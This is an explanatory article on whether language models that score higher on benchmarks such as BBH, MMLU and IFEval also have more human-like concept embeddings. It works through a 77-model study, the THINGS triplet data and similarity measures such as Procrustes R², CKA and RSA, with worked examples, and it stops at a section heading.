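# Do language models with higher benchmark scores have more human-like concept embeddings?

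## What is compared when a benchmark score is set against human concepts?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Developers and researchers rank these models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a marking scheme. The scores describe a model's knowledge, its reasoning or how reliably it follows instructions. Cognitive scientists study a different property of the models, which is whether they arrange concepts such as lion, owl and taxi the way people do. They call this representational alignment, the degree to which two systems, here a model and a group of people, show the same pattern of similarities over the same items.

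A model with high benchmark scores does not necessarily have human-like concepts. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) examined the relation in 77 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model with published benchmark results has a benchmark score and a measure of how closely its map of 128 objects resembles a map derived from human judgments.

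An embedding represents each concept as a list of numbers, which places it as a point in a space where distances stand for differences in meaning. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, give the example of "cat", which lies close to "kitten" and far from "truck". The position of a single point means nothing by itself, because rotating the whole space changes the coordinates but not the relations among the concepts. Cognitive scientists call these relations, as revealed by people's judgments, conceptual structure.

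### From one choice to a map

Someone who picks taxi as the odd one out from lion, owl and taxi has judged lion and owl to be closer to each other than either is to taxi. This choice gives two comparisons, because it ranks the pair lion–owl as more similar than both lion–taxi and owl–taxi. Researchers also use an anchored version of the task, in which one item serves as a reference. For example, they might ask whether a lion is more like an owl or a taxi. The answer "owl" gives only one comparison, because it doesn't show how similar the person thinks owl and taxi are. Both versions count as triplet judgments.

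People use numerical rating scales differently, so one person's seven out of ten can be another's five. Tamuz, Liu and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel*, preferred triplets partly because they avoid the need to reconcile these scales and partly because they tire people less. The third item in a triplet also provides context. In an example from Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, a tomato shown with milk and a table goes with the milk, because both are food. When it is shown with lipstick and a rock, it may go with the lipstick, because both are red, or with the rock, because people can throw both.

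A single judgment barely restricts a map. Suppose lion and taxi already have places on a sheet of paper. If lion is closer to owl than to taxi, owl must lie inside the circle centred on lion that passes through taxi. If owl is also closer to lion than to taxi, it must lie on lion's side of the line midway between the two. Each further judgment, about owls and badgers or taxis and tanks, rules out more positions. *Uniqueness of Ordinal Embedding* (Kleindessner and Luxburg, 2014) proves a 1960s conjecture that the full set of distance comparisons, without any actual distances, approximately fixes a large set of points up to a similarity transformation. The map can still be rotated, mirrored, shifted or resized, but its shape is approximately fixed.

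### The human judgments

The human map comes from THINGS, a database of 1,854 nameable objects. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, report 4.70 million odd-one-out choices by 12,340 people. In each trial, participants saw three photographs side by side and clicked on the object that seemed the odd one out. The researchers asked them to attend to the object but gave no other criterion, so they could choose by shape, use, colour or category. Participants worked online, were paid ten cents per twenty trials, and typically took a little under three seconds per choice. The 4.70 million choices are those left after the researchers excluded roughly 15% of about 5.5 million, from workers who answered too fast, too repetitively or with contradictory personal details.

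The 1,854 objects form 1.06 billion possible triplets, so the 4.70 million choices cover less than half of one percent of them. But the sampling was even, and each pair of objects appeared in about eight triplets on average.

People also disagree with one another. For triplets shown to many participants, a predictor that always named the majority's choice would be right about 68% of the time, compared with 33% for blind guessing. When the same person saw the same triplet again within a few minutes, they made the same choice about 86% of the time, which Hebart and colleagues regard as an upper bound because the gap was so short. Much of the disagreement therefore probably comes from differences between people rather than careless clicking. The human map averages over these differences, so a model that doesn't match it perfectly might still resemble some of the people.

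Another complication is that the participants judged photographs, one per object, with no label or caption, while the language models in the 77-model study received only the names. A photograph of a taxi shows its colour, its size relative to the street and perhaps a city behind it, but a model given the word "taxi" can rely only on what it has learned about these from text. Some of the 128 names are also ambiguous, including "bow", "fly", "mouse" and "tank", and the question does not indicate that the bow in the photograph was a knot with two loops rather than a weapon.

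*Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) avoided this mismatch by using word triplets that the human raters had also read as words, with at least 17 judgments per triplet. Most people judged "meow" to be closer in meaning to "cat" than "rat" was, while the internal representations of every model without instruction tuning placed "rat" closer. Photographs can't explain this gap because the raters saw none, but they might explain some of the gap in the THINGS comparison. The mismatch in THINGS affects every model alike, though, so it should lower the absolute level of alignment more than it changes how the models rank.

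### SPoSE, the method for people

To turn the human choices into coordinates, Hebart and colleagues used a method called sparse positive similarity embedding, or SPoSE, which Zheng and colleagues had introduced. Each object *i* has a list of numbers *x<sub>i</sub>*, none of them negative. The similarity of two objects is the dot product of their lists: multiply the first number of one by the first number of the other, do the same for the second numbers and so on, and add up the results. The probability that a person groups *i* with *j*, and so rejects *k* as the odd one out, is then

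$$P(i,j \mid i,j,k) = \frac{\exp(x_i \cdot x_j)}{\exp(x_i \cdot x_j) + \exp(x_i \cdot x_k) + \exp(x_j \cdot x_k)}$$

In an invented example with three dimensions, "animal", "vehicle" and "large", lion is (1.4, 0, 0.5), owl is (1.2, 0, 0) and taxi is (0, 1.5, 0.8). The dot products are 1.68 for lion and owl, 0.40 for lion and taxi, and 0 for owl and taxi. The formula then gives a 68% chance that taxi is the odd one out, 19% for owl and 13% for lion. The model includes minority answers such as owl, which some people will choose because lion and taxi are both large.

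The computer starts from random numbers and adjusts them to make the choices people made as probable as possible. A penalty on the sum of all the numbers pushes most of them to zero and removes dimensions that the data do not support. Zheng and colleagues kept the numbers non-negative and mostly zero to make them easier to interpret, since a non-negative number can be read as the amount of some property an object has, and most objects lack most properties. Their first fit, on 1.45 million choices, began with 90 dimensions and kept 49. Hebart and colleagues used the full data set and got 66 dimensions, including animal-related and colourful. Their embedding correctly predicted about 64% of the choices not used to fit it, close to the 68% ceiling.

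The number of dimensions depends on the method, so 66 is not a count of the dimensions of the human mind. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) describes a newer method that needed only 35 dimensions for the same choices and predicted new ones almost as well (63.97% against 64.12%). The similarities among objects seem to be a firmer finding than the number of dimensions.

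### Ordinal embedding, the method for models

Studdiford and colleagues selected 128 of the 1,854 objects to cover a range of familiarity, animacy, size and artificiality. They then asked each model anchored questions, such as "Which item is most similar to lion: owl or taxi?", and told it to reply with the item name only. The result is an answer-based embedding, reconstructed from a model's written answers to many similarity questions. Researchers can instead read an activation-based embedding directly from the numbers inside the model while it processes a word. Studdiford and colleagues said they relied on answers because no one has a general rule for locating the relevant numbers in models of different designs, and because giving people and models much the same test makes the comparison fairer.

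It also makes the comparison depend on whether a model can answer test questions at all. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with another question, as in an exam paper. An instruction-tuned model is a base model with further training in answering requests. For the base models, Studdiford and colleagues added the word "Answer:" after the question, so that an item name became the natural continuation. Instruction-tuned models can also fail to answer properly. When Linhardt and colleagues gave their word triplets to the instruction-tuned versions of OpenELM, a family of small models, they got almost no replies in a usable form. A poor answer-based map can therefore mean either that a model has unusual concepts or that it is bad at answering questions.

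Jain, Jamieson and Nowak (2016) showed in *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding* that, when some answers are wrong, the number of answers needed for good predictions grows in proportion to *d n* log *n*, where *n* is the number of items and *d* the number of dimensions. For 128 objects and 30 dimensions, with a base-2 logarithm, this comes to 30 × 128 × 7, or 26,880. This figure is a guide, because the theory gives the rate of growth but not the exact multiplier. Studdiford and colleagues collected 35,000 answers per model; the 128 objects form 341,376 possible triplets. They chose 30 dimensions because that many preserve over 95% of the variation in the human embedding of these objects.

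The method that converts the answers into points is ordinal embedding, so called because it uses only the order of distances. In the version by Tamuz and colleagues, closer items are chosen more often, according to a simple ratio. Write *D* for the squared distance between two points. The probability that the answer for lion is "owl" and not "taxi" is

$$P(\text{owl}) = \frac{\mu + D(\text{lion},\text{taxi})}{2\mu + D(\text{lion},\text{owl}) + D(\text{lion},\text{taxi})}$$

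where *μ* is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Ignoring *μ*, if owl lies at a squared distance of 1 from lion and taxi at 4, the probability of "owl" is 4/5, or 80%. Move taxi out to 9 and it becomes 90%. If the two are equally far away, the formula gives 50%. The computer shifts all 128 points until these probabilities fit the model's answers as well as possible. Studdiford and colleagues held back a fifth of the answers to check the fit.

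The human and model maps therefore came from different questions and different algorithms. To test whether the algorithms alone could produce a difference, Studdiford and colleagues applied both to people's anchored judgments of 77 concepts. The two resulting maps were nearly identical, with an agreement of 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This largely rules out the algorithms as a source of difference. The test doesn't show whether using photographs rather than words matters, because both maps were made from the same human answers.

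The axes of an ordinal embedding are arbitrary, unlike those of SPoSE, so the model and human embeddings must be aligned before they can be compared. The main alignment score in the 77-model study, Procrustes R², is the share of variation in the human embedding that the model's embedding reproduces after the best-fitting rotation, shift and rescaling.

### What the six benchmarks test

The other quantity is the model's benchmark score. Studdiford and colleagues used scores on six benchmarks with quite different tasks.

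MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects in the humanities, social sciences, natural sciences and other fields. Their difficulty ranges from elementary to professional, according to *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). GPQA is narrower and harder, with 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), specialists in the relevant field got 65% of them right, while skilled non-specialists got 34% right after more than half an hour with web access. MATH contains competition-style mathematics problems. MuSR (multistep soft reasoning) pairs a story, such as a murder mystery, with a question that takes several steps of inference to answer.

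BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) is a mixture of 23 tasks on which, when they were selected, no language model did better than the average human rater. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) puts the total at 6,511 questions. About half the tasks are what *Watch Your Steps* (2024) calls algorithmic, such as evaluating a logical expression or working out the order of a few objects from clues. A typical logic question would be to find the value of "True and not (False or True)", which is False. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) points out that other tasks call for common sense, a grasp of cause and effect, or even a sense of humour. It also notes that a model can get a respectable score by guessing, because eight of the 23 tasks have only two possible answers and five more have at most five.

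IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions and tests very little knowledge. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduces around 500 prompts built from 25 types of instruction that a simple program can check, such as "write in more than 400 words". For that instruction, the program counts the words and does not assess the quality of the essay.

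All six benchmarks have an answer key or a rule for marking, but the only standard for the triplets is what people tend to say. Saying that a lion is more like a taxi than like an owl is unusual, but it isn't an error in the way a wrong answer to a physics question is.

### Correlation, and what its square means

The correlation coefficient, *r*, measures the linear relationship between the two quantities on a scale from −1 to 1. If each model is plotted as a point, with benchmark score on one axis and alignment on the other, an *r* of 1 means that the points fall exactly on a rising straight line. An *r* of 0 means that no straight line fits the points better than a flat one.

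Suppose four models have benchmark scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80, and alignment scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. The trend is upward, but the second and third models are out of order. The correlation *r* is 0.8. Its square, 0.64, is the share of the variation in alignment that the best straight line accounts for. The remaining 36% is scatter around the line, which the benchmark score does not explain. Squaring rightly makes moderate correlations look less impressive, since an *r* of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation.

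With only four models, two unrelated quantities would produce a correlation at least as strong as 0.8, in either direction, about one time in five. With several dozen models, a correlation that strong would be very unlikely to arise by chance. *r* also ignores the level of the scores, so halving all four alignment scores in the example would leave it at 0.8. A strong correlation is therefore possible even if every model's map is rather unlike the human one, as long as the models with higher benchmark scores come somewhat closer to it. *r*², which describes a trend across many models, is easy to confuse with Procrustes R², which compares one model's map with the human map, concept by concept.

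### Why anyone would want to know

Cognitive scientists have long used neural networks, which include language models, as models of the mind. They treat what a network has learned as a stand-in for human knowledge and study how it develops. This is only worthwhile if the network's knowledge resembles human knowledge, and a researcher who needs a model of human concepts has hundreds to choose from. If benchmark scores closely tracked alignment with human concepts, she could pick a model from the top of a leaderboard. Otherwise she has to measure alignment herself, which took 35,000 questions per model in the 77-model study.

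People who evaluate models have a different reason to care about the answer. Studdiford and colleagues argue that if an existing benchmark already tracks alignment, its content suggests which abilities go together with human-like concepts, and that if none does, the standard tests miss part of what models can be good or bad at. They think this part matters, and cite earlier findings that models more closely aligned with people learn better from a few examples and make more human-like mistakes. A developer could raise a model's MMLU score by teaching it more chemistry without changing how it arranges concepts such as owls, taxis and banjos, and a leaderboard would show only the higher score.

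## Do models with higher benchmark scores match human concepts better?

In the 77-model study, models that score higher on each of the six benchmarks tend to have more human-like concept embeddings. The correlation is strongest for BBH (r = 0.74) and weakest for MuSR (r = 0.36). Even BBH scores leave almost half of the variation in alignment unexplained. The correlations cover fewer than 77 models because only some had public benchmark scores.

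### From 35,000 answers to an alignment score

Studdiford and colleagues set the number of anchored questions for each model using the formula 4 *d n* log *n*, which builds on a result by Jain and colleagues. With *d* = 29 dimensions (elsewhere they give 30), *n* = 128 objects and a base-10 logarithm, the formula gives 31,288 questions, which they raised to 35,000 as a safety margin. On average, each object appeared in about 820 questions and was the reference item in about 270 of them.

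The exact number of dimensions matters little. When the researchers refitted the map with 20 to 30 dimensions for three sizes of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, it predicted the held-back answers about equally well each time.

A map of only 128 objects could also misrepresent the full space of 1,854. To check, Studdiford and colleagues collected 1.2 million answers about all 1,854 objects from their best-aligned model, a version of Qwen2.5-14B, and one of the worst, the smallest Gemma 3. They then compared the positions of the original 128 objects within these larger maps to the human map. Alignment didn't change noticeably for the Qwen model and changed only slightly for the Gemma model.

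Once the computer has fitted a model's map to the human one, Procrustes R² is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert h_i - \hat{m}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert h_i - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where *h<sub>i</sub>* is the human position of object *i*, *m̂<sub>i</sub>* is the model's position after the fit, and *h̄* is the centre of the human map. The top of the fraction is the mismatch that remains after the best fit. The bottom is the total spread of the human map.

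Suppose that both maps have a single dimension. Lion, owl and taxi are at 0, 1 and 5 on the human map, and at 0, 3 and 6 on the model's map. The best fit shrinks the model's map by a sixth and moves it half a unit to the left, which puts lion at −0.5, owl at 2 and taxi at 4.5. The squared mismatches are 0.25, 1 and 0.25, for a total of 1.5. The squared distances of the human points from their mean add up to 14, so R² is 1 − 1.5/14, or about 0.89. The score is high because taxi is far from lion on both maps. Most of the mismatch comes from owl, which is halfway between the other two on the model's map but close to lion on the human map.

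Real models do much worse than this. The final ranking, which lists 75 models rather than 77, runs from 0.492 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct down to 0.025 for GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021. The median is 0.299.

### How strong the correlations are

Studdiford and colleagues correlated these alignment scores with benchmark scores for the models that had both. They do not state how many models had both, so the intervals in the last column are based on an assumed 40 models.

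| Benchmark | Correlation with alignment (*r*) | Share of variation in alignment (*r*²) | 95% interval for *r* with 40 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 0.74 | 55% | 0.56 to 0.85 |
| MMLU | 0.71 | 50% | 0.51 to 0.84 |
| IFEval | 0.68 | 46% | 0.47 to 0.82 |
| MATH | 0.61 | 37% | 0.37 to 0.77 |
| GPQA | 0.56 | 31% | 0.30 to 0.74 |
| MuSR | 0.36 | 13% | 0.05 to 0.60 |

These figures are for Procrustes R²; CKA and RSA give broadly similar results. If benchmark and alignment scores both roughly follow a bell curve, then for two models picked at random, the one with the higher BBH score will also be better aligned with human concepts about 77% of the time. For MuSR, the figure is about 62%, compared with 50% by chance.

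Studdiford and colleagues conclude that the existing benchmarks are insufficient because none fully accounts for the differences in alignment. That is true of each benchmark alone, though some of the 45% of variation that BBH leaves unexplained must be measurement error, which lowers any correlation. Combining two benchmarks can explain more. BBH and IFEval are only moderately correlated (r = 0.44), and using both to predict alignment would account for about 70% of its variation, provided that all the figures come from the same models. Adding MMLU to BBH would improve the prediction very little, because models that do well on one nearly always do well on the other.

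### How many models, and how certain the order is

The significance levels in the study give a rough idea of the number of models. For MuSR, Studdiford and colleagues report p < 0.05, which means that two unrelated quantities would produce a correlation this strong less than 5% of the time. The usual test computes

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

where *n* is now the number of models. With 31 models and r = 0.36, *t* is 2.08, just above the 2.05 that the 5% level requires. With 30 models it would fall just short. With 51 or more the correlation would also pass the 1% level, which the researchers use for other results and would presumably have reported here too. That leaves 31 to 50 models. The same reasoning works for the correlation of 0.44 between BBH and IFEval, for which they report p < 0.01, and gives 34 to 52. The count may also differ from one benchmark to another.

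Forty models is therefore a reasonable guess, and a sample that small leaves the correlations uncertain. The interval for BBH means that the benchmark could account for between 31% and 73% of the variation in alignment. For MuSR, the true correlation could be close to zero or as high as 0.60. Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the models as independent. Many belong to the same few families, such as Qwen, Gemma and OLMo, and several are successive training stages of a single model. Studdiford and colleagues checked how much their results depend on the choice of models by repeating an analysis on 10,000 random subsets of 50, but that analysis covered the models' design and training, not the benchmark correlations.

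The intervals in the table overlap heavily, but that alone doesn't show whether BBH predicts alignment better than the other benchmarks. All six correlations involve much the same models, so an unusual selection of models would tend to raise or lower them together. Williams's test accounts for this. With 40 models, it shows no clear difference between BBH and MMLU (p ≈ 0.44), IFEval (p ≈ 0.56) or MATH (p ≈ 0.12). BBH's differences from the two weakest benchmarks, GPQA and MuSR, are much harder to attribute to chance (p ≈ 0.002 or less). With another set of models, the order of the top four could easily change, but BBH would probably still be ahead of GPQA and MuSR.

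Studdiford and colleagues attribute the order to what the benchmarks test. In their view, judging similarity as people do depends more on broad knowledge of the world and the ability to apply it as instructed than on specialist knowledge or multistep reasoning. They think BBH and MMLU capture the broad knowledge and IFEval captures the ability to apply it. This is plausible, but the scores suggest a less interesting reason for the weak results of GPQA and MuSR.

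### Where the benchmark scores come from

The scores most likely come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, on which Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts open models, tested thousands of models under identical conditions. Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* lists the same six benchmarks as the 77-model study. The scale also fits. In the study's plot, the BBH axis runs from about 10 to 50. The leaderboard used BBH as a multiple-choice test, and given the number of options in each part, guessing would get about 29% of the answers right. The axis can't show plain percentages, because a model that got only 10% right would be doing far worse than guessing.

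The leaderboard's scores can be that low because they leave out what a model would get by guessing. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* gives the rule:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{share correct} - \text{share expected from guessing}}{1 - \text{share expected from guessing}}$$

Benchmark scores are rescaled so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100. A model that gets 60% on GPQA, which has four options per question, therefore scores 100 × (0.60 − 0.25)/0.75, or 46.7.

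The difference between the scales is large enough to confuse people who run the tests themselves. In *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*, a post on the company's forum, a user reports that Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, scored 18.61 on a test for which the leaderboard gave 9.57. Both numbers describe the same performance, because the leaderboard rescales scores so that guessing counts as zero. The test has ten options per question, so guessing gives 10%, and (18.61 − 10)/90 is 9.57%. The user's BBH score for the same model, 10.35, matched the leaderboard's. Llama-2-7B is also in the 77-model study, and the study's BBH axis begins at 10.35.

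This doesn't prove that the scores came from the leaderboard, but no other source seems to fit as well. If they did, the study's "MMLU" would be MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options instead of four and more questions that need reasoning, and its "MATH" would contain only problems of the highest difficulty level. It would also help explain why some models had no scores, because Hugging Face has archived the leaderboard and newer models would be missing from it.

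The change of scale doesn't affect the correlations, except slightly in two cases, because *r* doesn't depend on the units of either score. First, Hugging Face rescales each part of BBH and MuSR before averaging, so an extra percentage point on a part with two options adds twice as much as it would on a part where guessing scores about zero. Second, all scores below chance become zero.

This second rule matters for GPQA and MuSR, where many models are close to guessing. When Hugging Face relaunched the leaderboard with these benchmarks in 2024, its *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* reported that few models beat random performance on MuSR and that most came close to it on GPQA. In a copy of the leaderboard's table on Hugging Face, the best GPQA result is 47% correct, against 25% for guessing, while the best BBH result is 83%. If most models are guessing,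 the differences between their scores are largely luck, which does not correlate with alignment. MuSR's 0.36 may therefore reflect how hard MuSR was for these models more than the relationship between reasoning and human-like concepts. Stronger models with scores spread over the whole range might give a higher figure.

Another problem with the broad-knowledge explanation is that about half of BBH is algorithmic. The leaderboard divides BBH into 24 equally weighted parts, and six of these are versions of two puzzles, ordering a row of objects and tracking objects as people swap them. Neither puzzle requires knowledge of concepts such as owls. The parts on sports, films and sarcasm do draw on general knowledge, but a correlation with the total score can't show which parts are responsible. Separate correlations for the 24 parts would be more informative.

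### Models that break the pattern

Some models fit the trend well. Phi-3-medium-4k-instruct, a Microsoft model, was third on the relaunched leaderboard and is second in the alignment ranking, with 0.469. Others are far from it. Yi-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, scores 27.6 on BBH in the copy of the leaderboard's table, compared with 10.35 for Llama-2-7B, but its alignment is slightly lower (0.091 against 0.122). Both are base models, and Studdiford and colleagues observe that base models in particular often align less well than their BBH scores would suggest.

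A more prominent exception is GPT-5.4, a closed model that OpenAI released in March 2026. Studdiford and colleagues give its BBH score as 90.9, far above that of any open model in their study, but they found that several open models aligned better with people.

The source of GPT-5.4's BBH score of 90.9 is unclear. It can't come from the leaderboard, which covered only open models, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* doesn't include BBH among its academic tests. If the score is a plain percentage, as BBH scores usually are, it can't go directly on the same axis as the open models' scores, which use the leaderboard's scale. Assuming that GPT-5.4 was equally accurate on all 24 parts of BBH, 90.9% correct converts to about 86 on that scale. That is far above 50, where the study's axis ends, and above the 76.7 of the best model in the leaderboard's table. Differences in how the test was run, such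 as whether a model could reason at length before answering, might reduce the gap but are unlikely to close it. GPT-5.4 is also well ahead on other tests. OpenAI reports a score of 92.8% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, while no model in the leaderboard's table got even half of the full set right.

The comparison is valid even though the two scores are on different scales. It shows that a very high benchmark score doesn't guarantee the best alignment with human concepts. GPT-5.4's concepts aren't necessarily unusual, since a model can rank behind several others and still be well aligned.

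The ranking lists gpt-oss-20b 71st, with an alignment of only 0.087, but this score may well belong to GPT-NeoX-20B, an older base model by a different developer. OpenAI released a capable reasoning model called gpt-oss-20b in 2025, but the study's list of models cites the GPT-NeoX-20B paper for this entry. The low score is therefore not clear evidence of a third exception.

The opposite case is fastText, a 2016 program that learns a list of numbers for each word from the words that tend to appear around it. These lists are static, so "fly" has the same one whether the sentence is about insects or aeroplanes. fastText can't answer a question, follow an instruction or do a sum, so it could not get a meaningful score on any of the six benchmarks. Studdiford and colleagues still found that it aligned notably well with people. A model can therefore have a fairly human-like map of everyday objects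 without the abilities that benchmarks measure. Much of that map can seemingly be learned from simple patterns in which words occur together, perhaps because people write about lions and owls in similar ways, and about taxis quite differently.

fastText does have an advantage over the language models in this comparison. Its map comes straight from its lists of numbers, so it can't lose points for answering badly, as a base model can. The result is good evidence that high benchmark scores aren't necessary for human-like concepts, but weaker evidence that fastText has more human-like concepts than the language models it beats.

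### How high alignment could go

The best model in the ranking, at 0.492, reproduces just under half of the variation in the human map. Whether this is a poor result depends on the highest achievable score, which is probably well below 1. A second group of people could be used to estimate that score. If they answered the same 35,000 questions in words, and the same method turned their answers into a map, its Procrustes R² with the THINGS map would be the score to expect from a perfectly human-like model. It would fall short of 1 because the two groups would contain different people and because the THINGS group judged photographs. The 0.99 that Studdiford and colleagues obtained for their two algorithms can't be used as this estimate because both maps in that test came from the same people's answers.

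Other studies have found much closer matches between models and people, using different measures. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, gave a language model the same triplets that people had judged. The similarities in the model's map accounted for 80% of the variance in the concept distances derived from people's judgments. This figure isn't directly comparable to 0.492, because it concerns the distances between concepts, while Procrustes R² concerns the position of each one. But it shows that a model's answers can reproduce most of the pattern in people's answers when both judge the same triplets.

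Models' internal representations can also come close to human judgments. Linhardt and colleagues found that even small models can reach human-level alignment on their word triplets when these representations are compared. *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* first identifies the neurons, or single units of the network, that respond to a concept such as "cat". These neurons' activity patterns match human judgments about as well as people match one another. That is a modest standard where people disagree, so neither result means that a model could reproduce the average human map perfectly. But both make it unlikely that 0.492 is a limit on how human-like a language model's concepts can be. Some of the shortfall probably comes from the questions, the photographs or the way the models answer.

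The ceiling also affects how to interpret GPT-5.4's score. The twelve best models all score between 0.431 and 0.492. If the highest possible score is around 0.55, they have nearly reached it, the differences among them are mostly noise, and GPT-5.4 could not have scored much higher than the rest however human-like its concepts were. If the ceiling is closer to 0.9, GPT-5.4 could have scored well above the open models but did not, despite its much higher benchmark scores. In that case, the correlation of 0.74 would hold among weak and middling models, but benchmark scores would be poor predictors of how human-like the strongest models' concepts are.

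## Does the answer depend on the similarity measure?

The answer depends only a little on the similarity measure. Studdiford and colleagues repeated their benchmark correlations with two other measures, CKA and RSA, and all six benchmarks still correlated positively with alignment. The largest changes were drops of about 0.10. BBH, for example, fell from 0.74 to 0.64 under RSA, slightly below IFEval. But all three measures use the same answer-based embeddings, so their agreement doesn't rule out a fault in those embeddings.

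### Three ways to compare two maps

Procrustes R² compares positions. It is the share of the human map's squared spread that the model's map reproduces after the best fit.

CKA, short for centered kernel alignment, needs no fitting. It moves the centre of each map to zero and takes the dot product of every object with every other object and with itself. Two objects on the same side of the centre get a positive number, two on opposite sides get a negative one, and objects far from the centre get large ones. Each map yields a square table of these numbers. If *K<sub>ij</sub>* is the entry for objects *i* and *j* in the human table and *L<sub>ij</sub>* the entry in the model's, then

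$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

This is linear CKA, the usual version. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes it as essentially the angle between the two tables. Two tables that differ only by a constant factor have a CKA of 1.

RSA, or representational similarity analysis, uses distances. For 128 objects there are 8,128 pairs, and each pair has a distance *d<sup>H</sup>* on the human map and a distance *d<sup>M</sup>* on the model's. RSA is the correlation between the two lists:

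$$\text{RSA} = r\left(d^{H}_{ij},\, d^{M}_{ij}\right) \quad \text{over all pairs } i<j$$

RSA is a family of measures. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, defines it without fixing how to compare objects within a map or how to compare the resulting lists. For the second comparison, many researchers use Spearman's correlation, which replaces each distance with its rank. The 77-model study doesn't specify which version it used.

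All three measures ignore rotation, reflection, shifts and overall size. That suits an ordinal embedding, in which these properties are arbitrary.

### Four objects on two maps

Suppose people place lion at (−3, 1), owl at (−3, −1), taxi at (3, 1) and tank at (3, −1). The horizontal axis separates animals from vehicles. The vertical axis could represent colour, with yellowish lions and taxis above drab owls and tanks. Now suppose a model keeps the two categories but merges the members within each, placing lion and owl at (−1, 0) and taxi and tank at (1, 0).

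The best Procrustes fit scales the model's map up by a factor of three, which puts the animals at (−3, 0) and the vehicles at (3, 0). Each of the four objects is then one unit from its human position, so the squared distances add up to 4. The squared distances of the human points from their centre add up to 40, so Procrustes R² is 1 − 4/40, or 0.90.

CKA uses the dot products between objects. On the human map, lion's dot products are 10 with itself, 8 with owl, −8 with taxi and −10 with tank. On the model's map, they are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Multiplying the two rows entry by entry and adding the results gives 10 + 8 + 8 + 10 = 36. Each of the other three objects also gives 36, for a total of 144. The squared entries add up to 1,312 in the human table and 16 in the model's, so CKA is 144/√(1,312 × 16), or 0.99.

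For RSA, the human distances are 2 for lion–owl and taxi–tank, 6 for lion–taxi and owl–tank, and 6.32 for lion–tank and owl–taxi. The model's distances are 0 for the first two pairs and 2 for the other four. The correlation between the human and model distances is 0.998.

The model has lost the same information in each case, but the measures weight it differently. On the human map, the horizontal axis accounts for 36 of the 40 units of squared spread and the vertical axis for 4. Procrustes R² falls in proportion to the 4 units lost, or by a tenth. CKA compares dot products, which are already products of coordinates, and then squares them, so the axes count as 36² = 1,296 and 4² = 16, and the vertical axis makes up only 1.2% of the total. RSA falls very little because both within-category distances shrink by the same amount, and a correlation changes little if the short distances stay short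 and the long ones stay long.

RSA falls to 0.87 when it uses ranks instead of distances. People place the diagonal pairs only 0.32 further apart than the other two cross-category pairs, while all four are equally far apart in the model. This difference hardly matters when RSA uses the distances themselves, but it matters more with ranks, which keep the order of the distances and discard the size of the gaps between them.

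### What each measure ignores and penalises

Three more invented models show larger disagreements. The first gives category and colour equal weight, with lion at (−1, 1), owl at (−1, −1), taxi at (1, 1) and tank at (1, −1). The second starts from the exact human map and adds four dimensions, one for each object, on which that object is at 10 and the others are at 0. The third distinguishes the objects only by colour.

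| Invented model | Procrustes R² | CKA | RSA on distances | RSA on ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps category, loses colour | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Keeps both, with equal weight | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| Human map plus a private dimension per object | 0.60 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Keeps colour, loses category | 0.10 | 0.11 | −0.44 | 0.00 |

The equal-weight model contains everything in the human map, and tripling the length of its horizontal axis would reproduce the human positions exactly. But none of the measures allows one axis to be stretched on its own, so Procrustes R², CKA and RSA on distances all score this model below the one that lost colour altogether. Giving a minor distinction too much weight can therefore lower a model's score more than leaving it out.

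The private dimensions add 200 to every squared distance. All four objects are then between 14.3 and 15.5 units apart, so a lion is almost equally far from an owl and a taxi. RSA still gives a perfect score because adding nearly the same amount to every distance doesn't affect a correlation, but Procrustes R² falls to 0.60. Random error in a 30-dimensional map has a similar effect because it tends to increase all the distances by roughly equal amounts. RSA therefore penalizes a model with noisy answers less than Procrustes R² does.

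The last model's map is nearly unrelated to the main human distinction. RSA can be negative in this case, but Procrustes R² and the ordinary version of CKA can't fall below zero.

RSA and CKA draw on the same information despite these differences. The squared distance between two objects follows from their dot products:

$$d_{ij}^2 = K_{ii} + K_{jj} - 2K_{ij}$$

*The Geometry of Updates* (2026) uses this relation to prove that RSA depends only on the table of dot products. The link is exact for a version of RSA that squares the distances and subtracts the mean of each row and column from the table. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) study a distance built from the same quantities as CKA and note that it is proportional to the distance between two such tables. Ordinary RSA skips the squaring and subtracts only one overall mean, which is why, unlike CKA,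 it can ignore the private dimensions.

### The benchmark correlations under each measure

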